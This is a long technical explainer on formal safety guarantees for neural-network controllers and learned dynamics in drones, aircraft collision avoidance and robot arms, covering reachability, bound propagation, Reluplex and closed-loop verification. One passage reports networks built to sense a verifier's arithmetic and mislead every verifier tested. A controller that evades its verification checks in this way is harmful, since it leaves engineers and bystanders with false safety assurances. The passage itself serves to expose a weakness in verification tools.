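# Formal safety guarantees for learned dynamics models and neural controllers in robot manipulation and aerial flight

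## What a safety guarantee for a learned robot says, and how it is computed

A formal safety guarantee for a robot is a mathematical proof about its future motion. The proof assumes a set of possible starting conditions and a limit on external disturbances. It shows that every motion possible under these assumptions avoids a specified harm, such as a drone hitting a mast or a robot arm striking a person beside it. This includes motions nobody thought to test, whereas a test flight samples only one.

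Control engineers have long produced proofs of this sort for machines whose behaviour they could describe with fairly simple equations. Many robots now rely instead on neural networks, which are functions with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers that a computer tunes on data or in simulation. Nobody can tell how a network will behave by looking at those numbers. Much of the work on proving properties of networks began in computer vision, where a typical question is whether a small change to an image can change the label a network gives it. Such proofs are harder for a robot because its controller acts repeatedly, and each action affects the situation in which it acts next.

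### The robot as a closed loop

The state, x, is the list of numbers that describes the robot at one moment. For a drone these are usually its position, velocity, tilt and rates of rotation, twelve numbers in all. For an arm they are the angles and speeds of its joints, and if the arm is pushing a block, the position of the block as well. The controller, also called the policy, turns the state into an action:

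u = π(x)

For the drone, u might be four rotor thrusts; for the arm, a torque at each joint. The dynamics model f then gives the state a fraction of a second later, written x':

x' = f(x, u)

Putting the controller inside the model yields the closed loop, in which each action changes the state on which the next action depends:

x' = f(x, π(x))

It is convenient to write g(x) for the whole right-hand side. (Some authors treat time as continuous, and f then gives the rate at which the state changes.)

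A neural network can serve as the controller π, the dynamics model f, or both. Newton's laws describe a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, well enough that f can often stay an ordinary equation while a network does the flying. Friction and contact are harder to model when a block slides under a robot's fingertip, so engineers often train a network to predict the motion. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) presents a tool that accepts networks in either role. A network in π is the controller that will run on the robot, but a network in f only approximates the real dynamics, so a theorem about it carries over to the robot only if someone can also bound the approximation error.

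### Three kinds of claim

Nearly all guarantees proved about these loops take one of three forms, where x₀, x₁, x₂, … are the successive states.

Avoidance for a fixed time: from any start in the set X₀, the robot stays out of a forbidden region A for T steps.

R_t ∩ A = ∅ for t = 0, 1, …, T, where R₀ = X₀ and R_{t+1} = g(R_t)

Here R_t is the reachable set, all the states the robot can be in after t steps, and T is the horizon.

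Settling: from any start in a region S, the state converges to a target x*, such as a steady hover.

x_t → x* as t → ∞, for every x₀ in S

Permanent safety: a robot that starts inside a safe set C never leaves it.

if x₀ is in C, then x_t is in C for every t

Proofs that a robot will settle usually use a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that decreases at every step. Proofs that it will always stay safe usually use a barrier function, which marks the edge of the safe set.

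None of these claims can stand in for another. A drone that is guaranteed to settle into a hover may still hit a wall on the way there. A proof that covers five seconds guarantees nothing after that. An arm that never moves stays safe but does not do its task, so avoidance is often combined with a goal. In *Neural Network Verification in Control*, Everett (2021) counts a loop as verified only if its reachable sets miss every forbidden region and the last one lies entirely inside the goal.

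A safety question that can be answered for T steps may be impossible to answer for unlimited time. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, proved that no algorithm can decide, for every network controller, whether the loop ever reaches a given region. In their proof, the next state is just the controller's output, so the difficulty comes from repetition. A network with three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers can carry out one instruction of a two-counter machine, a primitive computer that can in principle run any program. Closing the loop runs the program, so deciding whether the state ever reaches the region would mean deciding whether the program ever halts, which no algorithm can do in general. For a single pass through a network built from the common ReLU units (defined below), the same question is NP-complete, which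 means that it can always be answered, though doing so can be very slow.

The theorem rules out a procedure that works on every controller, but an engineer needs a proof for only one. Engineers usually either fix T in advance or find a function, such as a Lyapunov function, for which checking a single step proves the result for all time.

### What the claims assume

All three formulas take f as given, and a real robot meets gusts, has a worn gearbox and measures its own position imperfectly. A usable claim therefore has to allow for error. A common way of writing the loop is

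x_{t+1} = f(x_t, π(x_t + ν_t)) + ω_t

where ω_t is the disturbance, ν_t is the sensor error, and each stays within stated limits. The proof must then hold for every value inside the limits, as if an opponent chose the worst gust at every step. Outside them it promises nothing. Everett notes that noise with no upper limit, such as the familiar bell curve, has no such worst case, and suggests cutting it off at a confidence interval. The result is then no longer quite a worst-case guarantee, since the noise will now and then exceed the cut.

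*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 ways to check robot behaviour, states that formal methods give strong guarantees only when the criteria, the state estimates and the assumed dynamics match the task. The criteria deserve as much attention as the other two. If the map places a mast a metre from its true position, a correct proof that the drone avoids the mapped mast does not show that it will avoid the real one. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) reports that methods which propagate sets of states through the control loop depend on highly accurate, deterministic models, and that most of their successes have been on small simulated systems such as quadrotors and simplified cars.

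### Tests and statistical guarantees

Test results need no model of the world, since the world takes part in the test. Their weakness is arithmetic. If a robot completes n independent trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, calculates a 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate of 13.9% after 20 trials without a failure and 5.8% after 50. By the same formula, ruling out a failure rate above one in a thousand takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. The formula also assumes independent trials, and trials that share an operator or a set-up are not fully independent. Engineers can also search for failures deliberately, which is called falsification. This finds bugs far faster than random trials do, but a search that finds none provides no safety guarantee.

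Statistical guarantees are stronger than tests but weaker than proofs. The most popular tool is conformal prediction, which *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and Yu, 2024) surveys. Suppose a network predicts where a drone will be in one second. The engineer runs it on past flights with known outcomes, records the size of each error, and uses the 95th percentile as a margin. The next prediction, plus or minus that margin, then contains the true position with 95% probability. This holds for any network and any distribution of errors, as long as the later flights come from the same distribution as the earlier ones. The guarantee no longer applies if the engineer calibrates the margin in still air and the drone then flies in a storm.

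Authors use "certified" both for a proof that nothing in a region is unsafe and for a probabilistic bound on how much of it is unsafe. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) uses the word in the second sense. With probability at least δ over the verifier's random choices, at most a fraction ρ of a certified region's volume is unsafe. A robot that spends most of its time in the unsafe part will fail more often than ρ suggests, so the paper's bound for the running robot also accounts for how concentrated its visits can be.

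### How a computer bounds a network

Proving that the drone avoids the mast requires its reachable sets, which are intractable to compute exactly for a nonlinear loop containing a neural network. Verifiers instead compute an over-approximation, which is a simpler set, often a box, that is guaranteed to contain the true one. If the box misses the mast, the drone does too. A method is sound if its answer "verified" is never wrong under the stated assumptions. An oversized box keeps the method sound but makes it less useful, because when the box touches the mast, the computation does not show whether the drone can hit the mast or the box is just too large. The excess size is called the looseness of the bound, and much of the work in this field aims to reduce it.

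A very small network shows where looseness comes from. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, introduce their method with the function

N(x) = ReLU(2x − 1) + 3

where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Let x lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The true outputs then run from 3 to 4: the function stays flat at 3 until x = 0.5 and climbs in a straight line after that.

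The multiplication and the additions are straight-line operations and cause no trouble. The ReLU has a bend, and bound propagation deals with the bend by trapping it between two straight lines. If the ReLU's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number m, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ m(z − l)/(m − l)

for any slope α from 0 to 1. Here z = 2x − 1 runs from −1 to 1, so the upper line is (z + 1)/2, which is simply x. With α = 0 the lower line is 0. Adding the 3 back gives

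3 ≤ N(x) ≤ x + 3

These bounds are sound and give the right overall range, but they are loose in the middle. At x = 0.5, the true value is 3, while the upper line is at 3.5.

Splitting the interval at 0.5 removes the looseness, because the ReLU then has no bend inside either piece. On the left half, z is never positive, so the ReLU gives 0 and N(x) = 3 exactly. On the right half, z is never negative, so the ReLU leaves it unchanged and N(x) = 2x + 2 exactly.

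Carrying lines through the network preserves the relation between input and output, which can give tighter bounds than carrying plain ranges, though ranges are simpler. Suppose N(x) is the next state of some system, and we want to bound how far the state moves in one step, N(x) − x, which truly lies between 2.5 and 3. If we know only that N(x) is between 3 and 4 and x is between 0 and 1, the difference could be anything from 2 to 4. Subtracting x from the upper line x + 3 gives an upper bound of 3, which is exact. The lower line 3 gives a lower bound of only 2, but α is free, and setting α = 1/2 changes that line to x + 2.5, which gives the exact lower bound of 2.5. Preserving this relation matters a great deal in a closed loop, where the question is nearly always how the next state relates to the present one.

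For a deep network the method, known as CROWN, works backwards from the output. It writes the output as a weighted sum of the last layer's units and replaces each bent unit with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the unit's weight. It then substitutes the layer before, and repeats until only x remains. The result is one straight-line bound on the whole network, and finding it takes about as much computation as the backward pass that produces gradients in training. Li and colleagues apply the method to any chain of elementary operations, including sines and products, not just networks, so f, π and a Lyapunov function can all go into one expression. The verifier then has to show that this expression is positive everywhere in a box of states.

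Cutting the interval also generalises to a method called branch-and-bound. The verifier bounds the expression on the whole box. If the bound is inconclusive, it splits the box in two, along either the longest side or the side to which the bound is most sensitive, and bounds each half. It discards the pieces it has proved and keeps splitting the others until none remain, it finds a counterexample, or time runs out, in which case the answer is "unknown". A graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of pieces at once, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Halving every side of a drone's twelve-dimensional box just once makes 4,096 pieces.

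The verifier alpha,beta-CROWN, which several of the later cases use, combines these parts. The alpha stands for tuning the free slopes by gradient ascent, and the beta for splitting on the two sides of a unit's bend and including the split in the bounds. The verifier first runs a quick search for a counterexample, because a property that has one cannot be proved. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranks it first of thirteen tools. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, which reflects how much the field values soundness.

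### Looseness in the loop, and in the arithmetic

In a closed loop, any excess in the computed boxes compounds, because the box for each step is the starting set for the next. Everett gives an example with a point mass controlled by a network with two hidden layers of five units each. The error measure compares the area of the computed box with that of the smallest box around simulated motions. Two methods that first bounded the network's possible actions, then passed those bounds through the dynamics, had errors of 654,556 and 70,218. They in effect allowed both the strongest and the weakest action in every state, though the real controller takes only one. A method that bounded the controller and dynamics together reduced the error to 1,590 in 0.017 seconds. Splitting the starting set into 16 pieces reduced it to 34, in under a third of a second.

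The theorems also assume exact real arithmetic, but the computer on the robot rounds. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order and precision of the arithmetic around them and change their behaviour in response. These networks misled every verifier they tested. They were designed to deceive, so the result shows a gap in the guarantee more than a likely fault in a drone. Rounding also affects ordinary verification. Ladner and colleagues had to fix the exact version of the software that re-runs each claimed counterexample, because a case close enough to the boundary can pass or fail depending on how the machine rounds. A property proved with a comfortable margin is therefore more reliable than one that barely holds.

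### Where verification can stand

Engineers can apply these tools at four points in a robot's life. The oldest approach, post-hoc verification, tries to prove the claim after training. It works on networks that somebody else trained, and it leaves the controller or model unchanged, so performance doesn't suffer. But ordinary training isn't designed to produce networks that are easy to bound, and when the proof fails the engineer may have to retrain and try again, a cycle that Shen and Chou single out as burdensome.

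The alternative is to include verification in training. The bounds consist of ordinary matrix operations, so a computer can differentiate them like any other part of the loss. Certified training adds a penalty wherever the guaranteed bound falls on the wrong side of zero, which gradually makes the network easier to verify. Each training step then takes more computation, and reducing the penalty uses some of the network's capacity that could otherwise go to the task. A low average penalty does not prove that the guarantee holds, so the trained network still needs a final check.

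In planning, the robot computes reachable sets for the action sequences it is considering and rejects or penalizes those whose sets come too close to an obstacle. The proof has to cover only the current state and the next few steps, which is far less work than covering every state the robot might enter. However, the bounds must be computed before the robot needs to act, and the guarantee covers only the planned steps.

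The Simplex architecture, the standard design for run-time safety checks, places a monitor and a switch between the controller and the motors. When the monitor detects an approaching violation, the switch hands control to a simpler backup. In Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from flying into the ground, the backup is a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre, as *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as limiting the learned controller's authority, not verifying it, so the controller can be arbitrarily large and opaque. The monitor and the backup must be proved safe instead, and a cautious monitor will sometimes interrupt a controller that was operating safely. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) showed in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous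 CPS* that checks during operation can replace an advance proof of the backup. They used these checks to prevent collisions in groups of simulated F-16s whose neural controllers occasionally issued unsafe commands.

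## Aircraft collision avoidance: why checking the network alone is not enough

Large commercial aircraft carry TCAS, a system that warns the crew of an impending mid-air collision and advises them how to avoid it. A newer family of systems, ACAS X, takes its advice from a table that engineers compute in advance. They use a probabilistic model of how encounters unfold, with a heavy penalty for collisions and a light one for unnecessary alerts. ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, advises turns. Its table is more than two gigabytes, which is a concern for certified aircraft hardware, so researchers trained neural networks to reproduce the table's scores in less than three megabytes.

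The result was 45 small networks, an early prototype that verification researchers have used as a benchmark ever since. Once a second, one of the networks receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle to it, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network outputs a score for each of five advisories, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. The advisories are "clear of conflict", a weak turn to the left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn either way at 3 degrees per second. The previous advisory and the time left until the aircraft lose their vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks runs. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU units.

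### What Reluplex proved

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) checked ten properties of these networks. Each property requires the outputs to meet a condition for every input in a given region. For example, one property is that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft.

To prove a property, Reluplex searches for an input that violates it. Such an input must satisfy a linear equation for every weighted sum in the network, plus 300 relations of the form y = ReLU(z). Reluplex handles the equations with the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems. It extends simplex by treating each unit's input z and output y as separate variables that may temporarily fail to satisfy y = ReLU(z), and it corrects them during the search. It splits the problem into two cases, one on each side of the ReLU's bend,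 only after correcting the same unit five times. Splitting on every unit could produce 2^300 cases. In practice, splitting on about a tenth of the units was often enough, because the resulting tighter bounds showed which side of the bend each remaining unit was on.

The straight-ahead property held on all 42 networks to which it applied. A property about distant, slow intruders held on 41 of 45, and the search ran out of time on the other four. Reluplex also found that one network could contradict the table. After a "weak left" advisory, and with a large vertical separation, it could output something other than "weak left" or "clear of conflict". The team planned to correct this by retraining. The tool used ordinary floating-point arithmetic and monitored the rounding error, so its proofs were not strictly sound. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the method to convolutional networks, which are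 common in image processing.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues also proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input to a ReLU network satisfies a given list of linear constraints, some on the network's inputs and some on its outputs. The output constraints describe the bad behaviour, so an input that satisfies the whole list makes the network misbehave, and a safety proof has to show that no such input exists.

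The problem is in NP because anyone can check a proposed input by running the network on it. To show that it is as hard as anything in NP, the proof encodes 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each of a set of variables so that every clause in a list holds. A clause holds if at least one of its three terms is true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU evaluates a clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃:

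y = 1 − ReLU(1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

This gives 1 if any term is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The network adds the results for all n clauses, and the output constraint requires the total to be n. An input that meets the constraint is a solution to the 3-SAT problem.

One step of the published proof needs a repair. Network inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, so the construction has to exclude the values in the middle. The paper tries to do this by requiring ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and a small number ε, but at x = 0.5 the expression is 0, which the constraint allows. Requiring x − ReLU(2x − 1) = 0 fixes this, because the only solutions from 0 to 1 are x = 0 and x = 1.

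The theorem means no algorithm can answer every such question in polynomial time unless P = NP. This is a worst-case result, and many questions about networks with 300 units turned out to be manageable. The theorem also covers only a single pass through the network.

None of the ten properties requires the two aircraft to stay apart. The straight-ahead property guarantees a turn, but whether the turn is enough to avoid a collision depends on the speeds, the turn rate, and the advisory one second later, when both aircraft have moved and a different network may be running. Katz, Barrett and colleagues left that question to future work.

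### Three studies of the closed loop

*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) examined the question for the same 45 networks. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Sydney Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) and *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) instead used VerticalCAS, an open-source research system that advises climbs and descents and is only loosely modelled on ACAS X. Sydney Katz is a different researcher from Guy Katz, who worked on Reluplex. None of these studies examined a system in service.

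| Study | Networks | Assumed motion | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katz, Barrett and colleagues | 45 ACAS Xu prototypes, 6 hidden layers of 50 units | None | Does a single pass have the property? |
| Bak and Tran | The same 45 | Exact turns at constant speed; intruder flies straight | Can an encounter end in a near collision? |
| Katz, Julian and colleagues | VerticalCAS, 5 hidden layers of 25 units | Random vertical accelerations with known probabilities | How likely is a near collision, at most? |
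| Teuber and colleagues | VerticalCAS, 6 hidden layers of 45 units | Continuous time; intruder mainly in level flight | Can an advisory ever lead to a near collision? |

Bak and Tran worked backwards from the collision, using assumptions that favour the system. Sensors are perfect, and the aircraft begins every turn immediately and flies it exactly. A system that fails under these conditions is unlikely to be safe with a slow pilot or a manoeuvring intruder.

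Bak and Tran start from the unsafe states, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and have no vertical separation. For a fixed turn rate the equations of motion are linear, so a matrix multiplication gives exactly the states that lead into a given unsafe set one second later. Only the earlier states in which the network would have output that turn matter. To find them, Bak and Tran round the state to a grid before it enters the network. Every grid cell then produces a single advisory, so they can run the network once per cell instead of bounding its output. They keep the cells with the matching advisory and step back another second. If no cells are left on any branch, the rounded system is safe. If a branch reaches more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles), where the system is not yet active, an encounter that starts normally can end in a collision.

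The rounding might have caused that collision, so the method replays it on the original networks. If the aircraft now miss each other, the method refines the grid and searches again. This process provably always ends, either with a safety proof for the rounded system or with a collision in the original one.

Finding a genuine collision usually took less than a minute. In one, an intruder flying at 1,113 feet per second approaches an aircraft flying at 140. The networks order a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the two still end up 309 feet apart. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might fix this. In a more worrying case, an aircraft flying at 114 feet per second has already moved out of the path of a fast intruder coming up from behind. The two would have missed each other without the system, but the networks order a right turn that takes the aircraft back into the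 intruder's path, and a minute after the start they are 253 feet apart.

A third collision, at the end of a 159-second encounter, seems to come from how the networks receive the angle to the intruder. When the intruder passes directly behind the aircraft, the angle jumps from −180 to 180 degrees and the advisory switches from "weak left" to "strong right", a few seconds before the collision.

Random testing would have missed much of this. Earlier evaluations of the system had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, so Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of that size for each of two kinds of encounter. Batches averaged 17 collisions when both aircraft were at the same altitude and 0.07 when they were converging vertically, so most of the vertical batches contained none. In the same-altitude simulations, no aircraft flying faster than 452 feet per second collided, but the backward search found a collision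 at 882 feet per second.

The method took 32 minutes to prove safety for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof applies only to the networks with the rounding step in front of them, not to the original networks. Just below that speed range, the method failed to prove safety, and the search found a genuine collision at 964 feet per second.

If the model lets both aircraft accelerate unpredictably, some sequence of accelerations will probably produce a collision, and the answer "unsafe" doesn't show how likely that is. To bound the probability, Katz, Julian and colleagues model the encounter as a Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action. Each second, the intruder accelerates upwards, downwards or not at all, with equal probability. The other aircraft responds one second late and, while instructed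 to climb or descend, accelerates in the wrong direction 20% of the time.

They divide the states into box-shaped cells. For each cell c, a verification tool finds A(c), a set that includes every advisory the network outputs anywhere in the cell. An upper bound P(c) on the probability of a near collision then follows from the bounds on the cells that come next:

P(c) = max over a in A(c) of Σᵢ pᵢ · Pᵢ(c, a)

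Here pᵢ is the probability of the i-th combination of accelerations, and Pᵢ(c, a) is the largest P of any cell that some point of c can reach under that combination. Cells in which the aircraft are already too close have P = 1. The formula uses the worst advisory in the cell and then the worst destination, so it can overstate the risk but never understate it.

The size of the overestimate depends on how the cells are divided. In a trial with the intruder descending at 90 feet per second, the team first used small cells only where the advisory changes. The bound 40 seconds before the aircraft met was 1, which is uninformative. It was this high mainly because the aircraft's motion could lead from each cell to several others, the formula always used the worst of them, and the excess built up over 40 steps. Splitting the cells where this mattered most lowered the bound to 0.0305 but raised the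 number of cells from 340,000 to 8.9 million.

For the full problem, ten days of computing gave an upper bound of 0.0605 on the probability of collision. This bound is for the worst starting state, in a model where the aircraft often moves the wrong way, so it is not an estimate of the overall collision rate. In the encounters that the team compared, the table that the networks imitate had similar, slightly lower collision probabilities. All these figures depend on the assumed accelerations, and real pilots and intruders could behave better or worse.

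**A guarantee without a time limit.** Teuber and colleagues call their method VerSAILLE. It doesn't follow the loop step by step at all. Its basis is differential dynamic logic, a formal language for systems that combine a computer's decisions with motion described by differential equations. In this logic, [α]ψ means that ψ is true after every possible run of the program α, and a star means "repeat any number of times". The safety claim is

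start → [(controller; motion)*] safe

In words: if the system starts in an allowed state, it is safe however long it runs.

Proving this directly for a network with hundreds of units is impractical, so the proof first replaces the network with a control envelope, a rule that permits every action known to be safe. Their introductory example is a car following another that drives at constant speed. Let p be the gap between them, w the speed at which it is closing, and B the strongest possible braking. The car can still avoid a crash as long as

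p ≥ w²/(2B)

Suppose the controller decides at least every T seconds. The envelope permits an acceleration a if the car will still have room to brake at the next decision:

p − wT − aT²/2 > (w + aT)²/(2B)

A further condition ensures that the gap doesn't close and reopen in between. Full braking is always permitted, so the controller always has a safe option, and no permitted action takes the car out of the region where p ≥ w²/(2B). The car therefore never hits the one in front, however long the journey.

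The remaining question is whether, in every state where p ≥ w²/(2B), a single pass through the network outputs an acceleration that the envelope permits. If so, the unlimited guarantee holds for the network too. This condition contains squares and products, but most verifiers accept only linear constraints. A second algorithm, Mosaic, approximates the curves with straight lines, passes the simplified problems to an existing verifier, and checks every violation the verifier reports against the exact formula.

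The VerticalCAS analysis used an envelope from earlier work on ACAS X and covered the networks for eight previous advisories, with the intruder in level flight. The networks that run after "do not climb" and "do not descend" passed. The other six failed, with between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of counterexamples each. In one counterexample, the network reverses a climb advisory to a descent, and a near collision follows six seconds later. When the intruder also climbs or descends, even the two networks that passed have counterexamples. The analysis leaves out "clear of conflict" advisories, so the two proofs apply only when a network issues some other advisory.

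VerSAILLE relies on an envelope that somebody has already proved safe, so it is consistent with Schilling and Zimmermann's theorem that no algorithm can decide safety for every loop. A safe network will still fail the check if it acts in ways the envelope doesn't permit.

### Why the loop is harder than the network

The property a network must satisfy depends on the machine it controls. Suppose a car is closing on another at 20 metres per second. It needs 40 metres to stop closing if its brakes deliver 5 metres per second squared, and 80 metres if they are worn and deliver half as much. At a gap of 60 metres, the same network telling the car to "keep going" for a brief moment may be safe with good brakes but is certain to cause a crash with worn ones. Mitsch concludes in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* that guarantees for autonomous systems have to come from analysing the network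 together with its environment. When the dynamics model is itself learned, the property must also account for the model's error.

The inputs that need checking also depend on the loop, and in ACAS Xu the previous advisory even selects the next network. If the engineer checks too few states, the proof misses some that occur in flight. If the engineer checks every conceivable state, the proof fails on states that never arise or in which a collision is already unavoidable. Retraining the network also changes which states can occur. To deal with this, Bak and Tran trace collisions back to their starting points, and VerSAILLE checks all states in a region that the envelope never leaves.

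A safety proof must also cover the time between the network's decisions, because aircraft can collide at any moment. Bak and Tran check for collisions only at whole seconds. This does not invalidate the collisions they found, but it weakens their safety proof. In the speed range they proved safe, two aircraft meeting head-on can close at up to 2,400 feet per second, which is fast enough to cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in less than half a second, between two checks. Bak and Tran note that enlarging the starting sets by a suitable margin would cover these gaps. Differential dynamic logic already covers them, because it lets the differential equation stop at any time and requires the safety condition to be true at that instant.

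The remaining difficulties concern the bounds themselves, and a one-dimensional example is enough to show them. Let the state be a single number x that changes according to

x′ = x + u, with u = −0.5x

A network with two ReLU units computes this controller exactly:

u = −0.5 ReLU(x) + 0.5 ReLU(−x)

Each step halves x. If x starts anywhere between −1 and 1, it is within ±0.5 after one step and within about ±0.001 after ten.

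Now suppose we bound the state and the network's output separately. The state lies in [−1, 1] and the output in [−0.5, 0.5], and both ranges are exact. Adding them gives [−1.5, 1.5] for the next state, which is three times too wide. Reaching 1.5 would require x = 1 and u = 0.5 at the same time, but the network outputs −0.5 at x = 1. A controller is meant to choose its action based on the state, and the separate ranges discard that correlation.

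The error compounds with each step. The next step starts from [−1.5, 1.5] and gives [−2.25, 2.25], and after ten steps the computed range is about ±57.7, which is 3^10, or 59,049, times too wide. The bounds keep growing even though the system converges to zero. A better network verifier would not help, because the bounds on the network were already exact.

This build-up of error severely limits proofs for real controllers. Mitsch puts the practical limit for closed-loop verification at seconds, while a flight can last hours. Teuber and colleagues tried four established closed-loop tools on a car-following network, starting from 0.009% of the states that their own method covers. One tool proved safety for a tenth of a second after 711 seconds of computing, and the other three reached no answer. Bak and Tran could follow an encounter for 159 seconds because their backward steps are exact for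 the rounded system, so this error does not build up.

In the example, the cure is to bound x + u as a single expression. The straight-line bounds from the previous section, with the free slope α set to 1, give

0.25x − 0.25 ≤ x + u ≤ 0.25x + 0.25

Over [−1, 1] these lines run from −0.5 to 0.5, which is the exact range, and the computed range now halves at every step, as it should. Set representations that keep such correlations from one step to the next extend the idea to many dimensions, and the quadrotor case uses them.

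Splitting the range of x also helps. If the verifier cuts it into k equal pieces at every step and still bounds x and u separately in each piece, the range changes by a factor of 1/2 + 1/k per step. With two pieces the range stays the same size, and with four it shrinks by a quarter each step, which is enough to show that the system settles. Splitting takes little computation with one variable, but a lot with the twelve variables of a drone.

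## A quadrotor with a finished neural controller: verification after training

A quadrotor's motions affect one another more strongly than those of two passing aircraft. Tilting it redirects its thrust, which changes its speed in every direction, and the controller responds by tilting it again. Researchers test their tools on a standard version of this problem at ARCH-COMP, a yearly "friendly competition" for software that verifies physical systems. Its AINNCS category (artificial intelligence and neural network control systems) covers control loops with neural controllers. Each team receives the equations of motion and a trained network, and has to prove that the system meets the specification without changing either.

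### The drone and its task

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the drone with the usual twelve state variables, including roll, pitch and yaw angles for its tilt and heading. Every 0.1 seconds, a network with three hidden layers of 64 units sets three commands, which stay fixed until the next update. The commands are the thrust above or below what the drone needs to hover and the two torques that roll and pitch it. The hidden units are sigmoids, smooth S-shaped functions that turn any number into one between 0 and 1.

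While the drone is level, its height h and upward speed v follow

dh/dt = v, dv/dt = u₁/m

where u₁ is the extra thrust and m is the mass, 1.4 kg. Once the drone tilts, the equations fill up with sines, cosines and products of velocities and rotation rates, and a verifier has to bound all of them.

The drone starts level and not rotating. Along each axis, it is within 0.4 metres of the origin and moving at up to 0.4 metres per second. Within five seconds, or 50 updates, it must bring its height to between 0.94 and 1.06 metres and keep it there. It may drift sideways any distance, and the model includes no wind or sensor error. This is a mild problem compared with a real flight, but most of the tools applied to it have failed.

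### From one control interval to a whole flight

A tool computes the reachable set one control interval at a time. It takes the set of possible states, bounds the network's output over that set, computes the states the drone could be in 0.1 seconds later, and uses those as the starting set for the next interval.

The bound propagation described earlier can handle the network, but a sigmoid curves everywhere, so two straight lines never fit it exactly, however finely the tool splits the input. Curved bounds can fit better. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification*, bound a smooth network f near a point c by

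f(c + d) ≤ f(c) + ∇f(c)·d + ½ dᵀHd + (L/6)‖d‖³

Here ∇f(c) is the network's slope at c, H is its curvature there, and L limits how fast the curvature can change. The last term covers what the first three leave out, and halving the size of the region divides it by eight. On a large region, that term dominates, and a less detailed bound can be tighter. The method therefore computes three bounds of increasing detail and keeps the lowest.

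With the commands fixed, the drone's motion over the next 0.1 seconds follows a differential equation that has no convenient exact solution. Many tools enclose the solution in a Taylor model, which is a polynomial plus an error interval. A one-variable example shows how this works. Suppose drag slows an object according to dv/dt = −v², and its starting speed v₀ lies between 0.9 and 1.1. A first guess at the speed after t seconds is

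v(t) = v₀ − v₀²t + r, with r somewhere in [−0.02, 0.02]

To test the guess, the tool substitutes the whole expression, including the error interval, into the equation of motion and integrates it up to t = 0.1. The resulting error lies between −0.005 and 0.018. Because this range is inside the original interval, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that the true speed stays within the guess throughout the 0.1 seconds. If the new error had extended outside the original interval, the tool would have tried a wider interval or a shorter time. Adding the next term of the polynomial, v₀³t², makes the error roughly ten times smaller.

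Unlike a plain range, the polynomial also records which starting speed leads to which later speed. Joining the Taylor models from successive intervals gives a flowpipe, a tube that contains every possible flight at every instant, including between updates.

### The wrapping effect

Errors build up quickly when a tool stores its sets in too simple a shape. Suppose the reachable set is a square and the next step turns it by 45 degrees. The smallest upright box around the turned square is 1.41 times as wide as the original, and its corners contain states that the system cannot reach. The next step turns this larger box, so the box around it must be larger still. After eight such turns, the true square is back where it started, but the computed box is 16 times as wide. This growth is called the wrapping effect, and it can occur even when the tool bounds each step as tightly as a box allows.

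Smaller steps make wrapping worse. Turning the square by 90 degrees in one step needs no extra room, but splitting the turn into two steps doubles the width of the box, and splitting it into ten multiplies the width by 3.8. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) describes a related trade-off. A controller that updates more often usually performs better, but analysing the same period then takes more steps. Each step adds error, so tools can prove safety for fewer states. The paper's method treats the controller as acting continuously. In each region of states, it replaces the network with a linear formula plus an error margin, which ordinary tools for differential equations can handle.

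Zonotopes avoid most wrapping. A zonotope is the set of points

c + e₁g₁ + e₂g₂ + … + eₚgₚ, with each e between −1 and 1

where c is the centre and each g is a fixed direction. To rotate the set, the tool rotates c and every g, and the result is exact. The symbols e also preserve correlations. In the one-dimensional example of the previous section, the state is x = e₁ and the controller's output is u = −0.5e₁, so their sum is 0.5e₁, the correct answer. Nonlinear motion adds new directions to cover its errors. To keep the list short, tools merge the small ones into a box, which lets a little wrapping back in. Polynomial zonotopes also allow products of the symbols, such as e₁e₂, and can therefore follow a set as it bends.

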